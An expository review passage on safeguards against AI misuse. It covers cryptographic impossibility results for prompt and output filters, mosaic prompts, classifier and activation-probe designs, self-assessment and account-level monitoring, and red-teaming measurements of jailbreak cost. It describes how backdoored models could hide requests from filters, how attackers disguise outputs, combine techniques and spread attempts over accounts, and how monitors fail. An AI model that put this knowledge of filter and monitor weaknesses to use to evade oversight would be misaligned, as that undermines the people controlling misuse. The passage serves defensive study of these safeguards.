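Theorems 2 and 3 cover any prompt filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The filter may be stronger than the model. In Theorem 2, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In Theorem 3, the attacker encrypts the request with the model's public key. The filter may also know this key, but only the model can decrypt the request. Both theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions than Theorem 1, but they require a model that cooperates with attackers, which someone could build deliberately. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a company could put a backdoor in a client's machine learning system and sell the key to the highest bidder.

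A filter might instead reword every prompt to destroy anything hidden in it. Theorem 5 shows that this also fails if the attacker and the model share a key and the hidden signal survives the rewording. For the signal, the proof uses a watermark, which lets the maker of a text recognise it later. No known watermark survives every kind of edit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that paraphrases heavily.

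### Answers whose harm is hard to judge

Theorem 1 concerns only filters that read the prompt. A filter on the output could still block the answer, because the model gives it in plain text.

Theorem 4 extends the argument to output filters, including ones that run longer than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

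In the proof, a "harmfulness oracle" scores each answer, representing what happens in the world after someone acts on it. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle, though both may have learned from earlier examples of its scores. The model hides a harmful message in ordinary-looking text, behind a puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve. The oracle has no time limit, so it solves the puzzle and scores the text as harmful.

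The proof therefore constructs the measure of harm as well as the model. To apply the theorem to a real harm, we have to ask whether the world, like this oracle, reveals the harm only after far more work than a filter can do.

Plain instructions for making a toxic gas don't meet the condition. They must be clear enough for the user to follow, so a chemist can recognise them and a good classifier probably can too. The same instructions might meet the condition if the model hid them in a puzzle inside a harmless-looking text. Ball and colleagues point out that any user willing to do the computation could then solve the puzzle. But the attacker would need a model that could hide its answer this way.

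Software and complicated advice are better candidates. A program can look ordinary and do damage only in circumstances that nobody tests. For advice, Ball and colleagues imagine a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the business exclude clients with certain characteristics. The risk of a proposed experiment may also become clear only when someone carries it out.

Even so, a harm that is hard for a reviewer to spot may be easier to find than the solution to a time-lock puzzle. A careful auditor might notice which clients the business plan leaves out. Theorem 4 gives reason to worry about filtering complex plans and code, but little reason to doubt that a filter can recognise a plainly written recipe for a weapon.

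### A model that exists only in the proof

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to all current and future filter-based systems. Marinov and Fitzgerald read it more narrowly. The theorem shows that for every ordinary model, someone could build a malicious version that defeats weak filters, but not that attackers can already jailbreak any particular deployed model.

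Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the team began by asking whether people can align language models from the outside, without understanding how they work. A single counterexample is enough to show that no method works for every model. This result matters most to an outside body, such as a regulator, that has to filter a company's model without seeing its weights. Ball and colleagues therefore argue that government auditors should have access to the weights. A developer has an easier task because its filter only has to work on a model it built and can inspect.

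Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but cite an example from the history of cryptography in its defense. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum by exploiting a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The example is a good reason to take contrived weaknesses seriously. But that program already had the flaw, and nobody has shown that a deployed language model searches the randomness of its prompts for puzzles.

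Small experiments by Ball and colleagues provide some evidence that the underlying imbalance matters in practice. Harmful prompts in simple disguises got past two public filters more often than plain ones in nearly every case, and a capable model could still understand the disguised prompts. These disguises were far weaker than a time-lock puzzle, so a better filter could learn to detect them.

In *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, NIST, the American standards agency, announced a separate proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands all adaptive prompts, which is the usual argument for updating filters. NIST recommends that organisations keep looking for weaknesses and repairing them. This works for jailbreaks that a filter can learn to recognise, but not for the prompts in Theorem 1, because an updated filter would still run too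 briefly to solve the puzzle.

### Stronger filters and filters that look inside

Theorem 1 does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Such a filter could solve the puzzle and read the request. Marinov and Fitzgerald warn that an attacker might still find inputs that get past it, since it would be a large model with weaknesses. They also argue that there would be no reason to keep the untrusted model. This second argument is less convincing for a company that already has one good model and could run another copy as a checker. The company would pay roughly twice as much per request, which may be acceptable for the most dangerous subjects.

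A safeguard could use less computation by reading the model's internal states. The filter in the proof receives only the prompt, so it has to solve the puzzle itself. The model must recover the request before it can answer, so a program that reads its activations at that point could use the recovered request without solving the puzzle again.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) showed how small such a program can be. They trained activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text, on Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe had 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% of the model's size, and ran in under a millisecond. On three test sets, their F1 scores were 99%, 83% and 84%. An F1 score is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms.

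Khatri and colleagues measured the 99% on plainly worded prompts, leaving out the disguised ones in that collection. They did not test the probes against an adaptive attacker. A model built to deceive might also represent the recovered request in a form that a probe can't recognise. So Theorem 1's assumptions don't cover probes, but that does not make them secure. Developers have already deployed classifiers that read activations.

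The 2026 paper concludes that filtering requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. The success of small probes shows that the second requirement can be met with very little extra computation, because a probe shares the computation the model already does.

### Whether safety belongs inside the model

Ball and colleagues argue more broadly in the 2025 paper that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment, so developers can't make a capable system safe by leaving the judging to a separate filter.

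Ball and colleagues apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that the guard would be good at predicting the effects of a plan but not built to carry plans out.

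In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) approach the problem from computer security. They doubt that a model can reliably censor itself, because attackers had already bypassed safety training repeatedly, and they ask whether an outside censor would do better. They give three arguments that no method of judging text can guarantee safety unless it severely restricts what the model is useful for.

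The first uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. A censor therefore can't correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, this applies only to programs with unlimited memory, but note that malware detection is hard in practice too.

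Glukhov and colleagues' second argument is about encoded answers. If a forbidden text stays forbidden when the model writes it in a code the user can read, a censor has to block the coded version too. But any text could be the coded version of something else. A censor that checks only the answer, and has no information about which codes the user knows, must then allow everything or block everything. The argument requires a model that can apply the code accurately. They concede that it also fails against a censor that checks the user's request as well as the answer.

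The last argument, and the hardest to answer, is that a user may be able to get a harmful result by asking for harmless parts in separate conversations and combining them. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. For example, code that encrypts files is part of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, but it also has many legitimate uses. The researchers compare mosaic prompts to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots together poison a person, each by doing something that seems innocent to it.

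Unlike the theorems about filters, this argument applies equally to safeguards inside the model. A model with excellent judgment would still help with each part if it saw only that part. Longer memory or monitoring across conversations might reveal the pattern, but a user with several accounts could avoid both. The attack requires a user who knows which parts to ask for and how to assemble them. That may be easy for someone with programming experience and much harder for a novice trying to make a weapon, because that knowledge is the main thing the novice lacks.

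*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up to the paper, argues that robustness to jailbreaks therefore gives a false sense of safety. It recommends measuring how much a set of answers helps someone infer dangerous information, instead of judging each answer alone. It concludes that proper defences inevitably make models less useful to honest users, because much knowledge has both good and bad uses.

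Glukhov and colleagues propose treating misuse as an ordinary security problem. Security engineers rarely expect to detect every malicious input, so they limit the damage by controlling who may use a system, monitoring users, and keeping untrusted material away from sensitive tools and data.

The two groups agree that a filter reading text from outside the model can't give a guarantee, but neither shows that its own alternative can. Ball and colleagues proved nothing about whether training can give a model good judgment, and the evidence on refusal training so far is not encouraging. Their theorem is a better argument for inspecting a model's internals than for trusting its decisions. Glukhov and colleagues discussed methods that read internal states only to say that guarantees would be hard to establish for these too.

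### What a guard can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. For a model that could produce any finite text, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, so every guard that blocks all such programs also blocks infinitely many harmless ones.

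Real models have a maximum output length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard must therefore exist, even if only as an enormous list. Amer and colleagues note that Ball and colleagues' cryptographic results address a different problem, because there may be no efficient filter even when an exact one exists.

Neither result sets a minimum for how often a guard makes mistakes in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted output. Finding that guard may be impossible in practice, and an attacker won't keep to the usual pattern. If a fraction α of uses come from attackers, who succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

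α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, however accurate the guard is on everyone else's requests.

Policies about actions are easier to enforce exactly. A monitor that sees every action a program is about to take, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions without predicting what the program will do or understanding why. Such a monitor could stop a deceived agent from sending files to unapproved addresses. It can't stop a person from following instructions at home, because it doesn't see what that person does.

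## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the monitoring of outputs

A provider's last chance to keep instructions for making a weapon from reaching someone is while the model is writing them. Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters hardly applies to plainly written instructions. Anthropic has described two generations of the classifiers it uses for this, called Constitutional Classifiers, which mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents them as one of several layers, alongside slower monitoring of past conversations, access controls and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Most of the evidence about the classifiers comes from the company's own tests.

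### Why an answer can be easier to judge than a question

An attacker needs a usable answer, and disguising the answer tends to make it worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks that disguise the model's output. Its accuracy on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other. This difference concerns the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

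Questions that sound dangerous also often get harmless answers, because the model refuses or gives only general information. A filter that checks only the question blocks these exchanges for no benefit. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 6,998 pairs of questions and answers, 3.6% of them harmful. When the classifiers were given only the question, more than half of the exchanges they blocked were safe. The test put them at a slight disadvantage, because they had been trained on questions and answers together.

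*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) describes a classifier for reviewing logged conversations. With false positives limited to 5%, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers. The next best results were 66.1% for requests and 65.7% for answers, so not every classifier catches harmful answers more often than harmful requests.

A separate check also helps because models sometimes answer requests that they would label harmful if asked. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 evaluation, found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

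### The first system, January 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution" of written rules about what a model may and may not help with. This is a different document from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The version for chemical weapons allows a model to explain high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but not to help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals or scale up their production.

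The researchers turned the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests covering every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating and rephrasing them and by adding known kinds of jailbreak.
3. A model generates further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers train two language models on the results, together with a large stock of harmless text from contractors.

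When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. The harmless categories help the classifiers learn to distinguish harmful content from harmless content, which reduces false positives.

One of the two classifiers reads the user's input and can block it before the model answers. The other reads only the output. Chatbots show users an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold. In training, the researchers minimise

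loss = λ*N* + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. *N* measures how badly the classifier predicts the next token. Including it with weight λ limits how much training for the new task distorts the underlying language model.

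The researchers could set *p*ₜ to the latest estimate or to the highest one so far. Using the highest matches how the system works, because once the system has stopped an answer, later harmless words make no difference. The highest estimate performed better in their tests but was harder to train with, so they recommend starting training with the latest estimate and gradually shifting to the highest.

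Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, the first of which was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. They invited 405 people to attack it, set them ten questions about weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack initially appeared to succeed because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag.

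The second version was meant to be practical, and its rules covered chemical weapons. The researchers ran automated tests on it with jailbreaks kept out of its training. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and led the system to refuse a further 0.38% of requests from real users.

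The January 2025 results therefore describe two systems, one that people had attacked for thousands of hours and another that was practical to deploy. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, had produced one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers.

### Reading the question and answer together

Further attacks exploited the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. If a question gives ordinary words a hidden meaning, the answer may look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. A question may also look harmless until the model begins to answer it.

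The January 2026 redesign uses an exchange classifier, which checks each new part of the answer in the context of the question. Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by paying people to attack both, using eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

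Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

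### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most exchanges don't need such careful reading, so a cascade saves computation by running a small classifier on everything and sending only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage detects sensitive topics, whereas Anthropic's detects signs of a jailbreak.

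In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second-stage one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking an exchange with the second classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier by itself.

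Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No participant in the bounty found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but the researchers note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system using automated tools and substantial effort.

### How the probe works

Since screening accounted for most of the cascade's cost, the next step was to make it almost free. A language model computes activations for every token anyway, and an activation probe can reuse them. For an exchange up to token *t*, the probe calculates

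*z*ₜ = *w* · ψₜ + *b* and *p*ₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

ψₜ is a long vector containing the activations from all the model's layers at that token. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the second formula turns this score into a probability of harm.

A probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

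A single odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers average the scores over the latest *M* tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*

They found that averaging scores over *M* = 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −4. Without smoothing, the probe would give a 99.97% probability of harm at that token. With smoothing, the score is −3.25 and the probability is less than 4%. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is also 3 and the probability is 95%. Smoothing therefore removes isolated spikes but keeps sustained signs of harm. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

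Another difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for this shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers instead weight each position's contribution to the loss by

*w*ₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ)

where the sum covers all positions in the exchange. (These weights are separate from the weights *w* in the probe.) A position with an average score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, training concentrates on the part that already looks most harmful and leaves the innocent opening alone. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates on the worst false alarm, which makes sense because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

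On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the successful jailbreaks. That was nearly as good as the second-stage text classifier, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. However, nobody had designed these attacks to fool the probe.

### Why a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes

A second classifier adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when their errors are identical.

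Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts in their collection. Two text classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly than the probe and a text classifier did. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data.

This is probably because text classifiers all work from the same words, so a disguise that gets past one will often get past another. The probe instead uses the activations of the model that must interpret the question correctly to answer it, and these may contain signs of harm that the words don't. Anthropic argues that these internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the final output.

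This explanation fits the earlier finding that models can represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. A probe can still be attacked, though, because an attacker's text also affects the activations it reads. The evidence shows that the two kinds of classifier work well together, but not that their errors are fully independent.

### The final system and its red-teaming

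In the final design, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. It shows each design's compute use relative to their rebuilt version of the first-generation system.

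| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

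The often-quoted 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the first-generation design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the original classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, the new system would add about 3.5% of that, or 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% figure from January 2025. The rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs.

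People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. If the exchange classifier were no better than the first-generation design, attackers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities in it about a quarter of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in their favor less than 5% of the time. Even this calculation is rough, because the designs protected different models and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between tests.

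A bigger concern is that hours of human effort may be a poor measure of resistance to an automated attacker. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties on biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of deployed classifiers, the automated system did better than the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. A bounty that turns up few jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of security, although the comparison doesn't show that the automated system found universal jailbreaks.

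### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

- harmful exchanges flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- harmless exchanges flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Only about 1.9% of the flagged exchanges are harmful. In general, if a fraction π of exchanges is harmful, the classifier catches a fraction *r* of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

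π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching every harmful exchange would barely help, because it would add only five correct alarms to about 5,000 false ones. Reducing false positives would help far more. In the same example, a false-positive rate of 0.38% would mean about 38,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.005% would mean 500, and about one alarm in six would be correct.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds. Blocking 5,000 harmless answers among 10 million exchanges may be acceptable if it also stops 95 dangerous ones, but banning or reporting 5,000 innocent people would not be. A provider can therefore block an answer after one alarm but needs more evidence before acting against a person. Scientists who work with dangerous materials will also trigger far more false alarms than most people.

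### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

More evidence can come from slower monitoring, which looks for patterns in conversations after they happen. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic introduced publicly in October 2026 and had used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful and whether it refused, and gives the type of harm, a priority score for human review, and a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see this exchange.

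The method needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations still in memory from processing the conversation, whereas a separate classifier would have to process all the text again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count any misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

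Better models give better assessments. 凤凰网 describes a test of four models of different sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. The method also worked on types of misuse missing from its training examples. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks as they happened. It lowered the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered a block and try something else. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no such feedback. Every day, the company groups the resulting flags by organisation and reports organisations with many serious flags to its safety team.

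Grouping flags by customer is necessary because a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless conversations. If a harmless customer and an abusive one each have 50 conversations in a day, the harmless customer gets half a flag on average. If false alarms are independent, the chance that the harmless customer gets ten or more is below one in ten billion. If all 50 of the abusive customer's conversations are harmful and the monitor catches 78% of them, it raises 39 flags.

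In practice, false alarms are not independent of one another. A toxicologist may ask similar questions all day and trigger the monitor repeatedly, so someone still has to read the conversations before banning the account.

According to 凤凰网, the method uncovered more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, all by a single customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, the method also led Anthropic to a group using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams.

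### What monitoring an account can reveal

Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in either case, but thousands of clicks on advertisements would reveal the fraud. Monitoring across interactions could also reveal the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues describe, if the provider can connect the accounts involved.

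Anthropic's investigators combine such signals with other evidence. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance of dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. That might reflect stronger safeguards, but Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use only in June, and the report can't show how much misuse went undetected.

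Anthropic (2026) says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Misuse may not have grown eightfold, because the company also bans accounts for other reasons, such as using Claude from a region where it isn't available.

Account monitoring often works too slowly to prevent the first harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025, after the attackers had used Claude in attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations. When hacking or fraud continues for weeks, stopping it partway through can prevent much of the damage. If a user needs only one dangerous answer, a review that night is too late to withhold it, but may still give the authorities time to act.

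### Automated attacks and the case for looking across queries

In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated searches generally need many attempts and use the failed ones to improve later ones. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately lets an attacker keep trying, however many attempts it has blocked. A monitor that tracks blocked attempts across exchanges can shut down the account before the search succeeds.

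Suppose a classifier catches 95% of an attacker's attempts, independently of one another. By the fourteenth attempt, the attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success, but has also been flagged about 13 times on average. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user would need about 26,000 exchanges to collect that many flags.

The red-teaming data show that attackers can stand out from ordinary users. To exclude people using the bounty's free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries, a threshold 100 times the refusal rate for ordinary traffic. Bounty participants can continue after thousands of refusals, but a provider could stop a real customer much earlier.

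An attacker can respond to monitoring by spreading attempts over many accounts, or by developing the jailbreak on another system and using it only after it works. Monitoring then has to link the attacker's accounts or detect the finished jailbreak in use. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates patterns across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks.

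This kind of monitoring requires access to conversations, which some business customers don't let Anthropic keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a tool that Anthropic opened for public testing in November. It searches for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage.

Monitoring also fails if a provider forgets to turn it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The logging that might have revealed the problem was off too. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clear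 misuse, but Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors before April 2026.

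## The 2026 test of what it costs to break deployed safeguards

Most of the evidence that deployed classifiers work comes from the companies that built them. In July 2026, FAR.AI published its *AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimated the cost of a successful attack on the leading models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Researchers attacked all four in the same way through each company's ordinary developer interface, where the provider can run filters as well as rely on the model's refusals.

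### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

The researchers collected 67 techniques for getting round safeguards, mostly adapted from published papers, code and online forums. A jailbreak usually combines several techniques, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations of these 67. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together another 500.

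The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and half were plainly harmful. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers worked in three rounds:

1. Try each combination on eight requests per domain, and keep it for the domains where it works on at least half.
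2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests in the same domain, with the same threshold.
3. Try those that remain on all 72 requests in the domain.

They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average spending per random success |
|---|---|---|---|
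| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Without a jailbreak, all four models refused almost all the chemistry and explosives requests, so a test of average-case reliability on those requests would have shown little difference between them.

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert relied on a small set of effective techniques and did not tailor them to any model. Expert and random attacks did best against the same models in the same domains, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs involving Grok and Gemini. Expertise therefore seems to have made attacks on known weak points more efficient without revealing new ones.

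The counts are probably too low, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. On 600 answers that people also labelled, the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates held for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%.

The biology results are the most doubtful. The judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, so at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would average only 67%. This may be part of the reason random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. But the judge can't have made success impossible, because ten of the expert's combinations reached the biology threshold on Grok 4.3, the previous version of Grok.

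### What zero successes in 1,000 tries can show

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations doesn't mean that none exists. Statisticians often describe the uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. After zero successes in *n* tries, the top of this range is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For *n* = 1,000, this is 3.84 / 1,003.84, or about 0.38%. If the true rate were that high, about 380,000 of the 100 million combinations would work, and an attacker choosing at random would find one about every 260 tries.

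This calculation applies only to random combinations of the 67 techniques. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale, but it notes that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed disguises had almost stopped working on those two models and that most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

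Other researchers had got past the safeguards of two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, before FAR.AI tested Fable 5, Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

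A zero on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that common, ready-made attacks fail, but much weaker evidence that an attacker who studies one model and keeps adjusting would fail too.

### The AI Security Institute's record of hours and minutes

The institute does try to imitate such an attacker. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks that recover nearly everything a similar model without safeguards would provide, and they record how long this takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the times for two models released six months apart. Davies's talk about the institute's work, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), gives matching figures for other comparisons.

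| Comparison | Faster jailbreak | Slower jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

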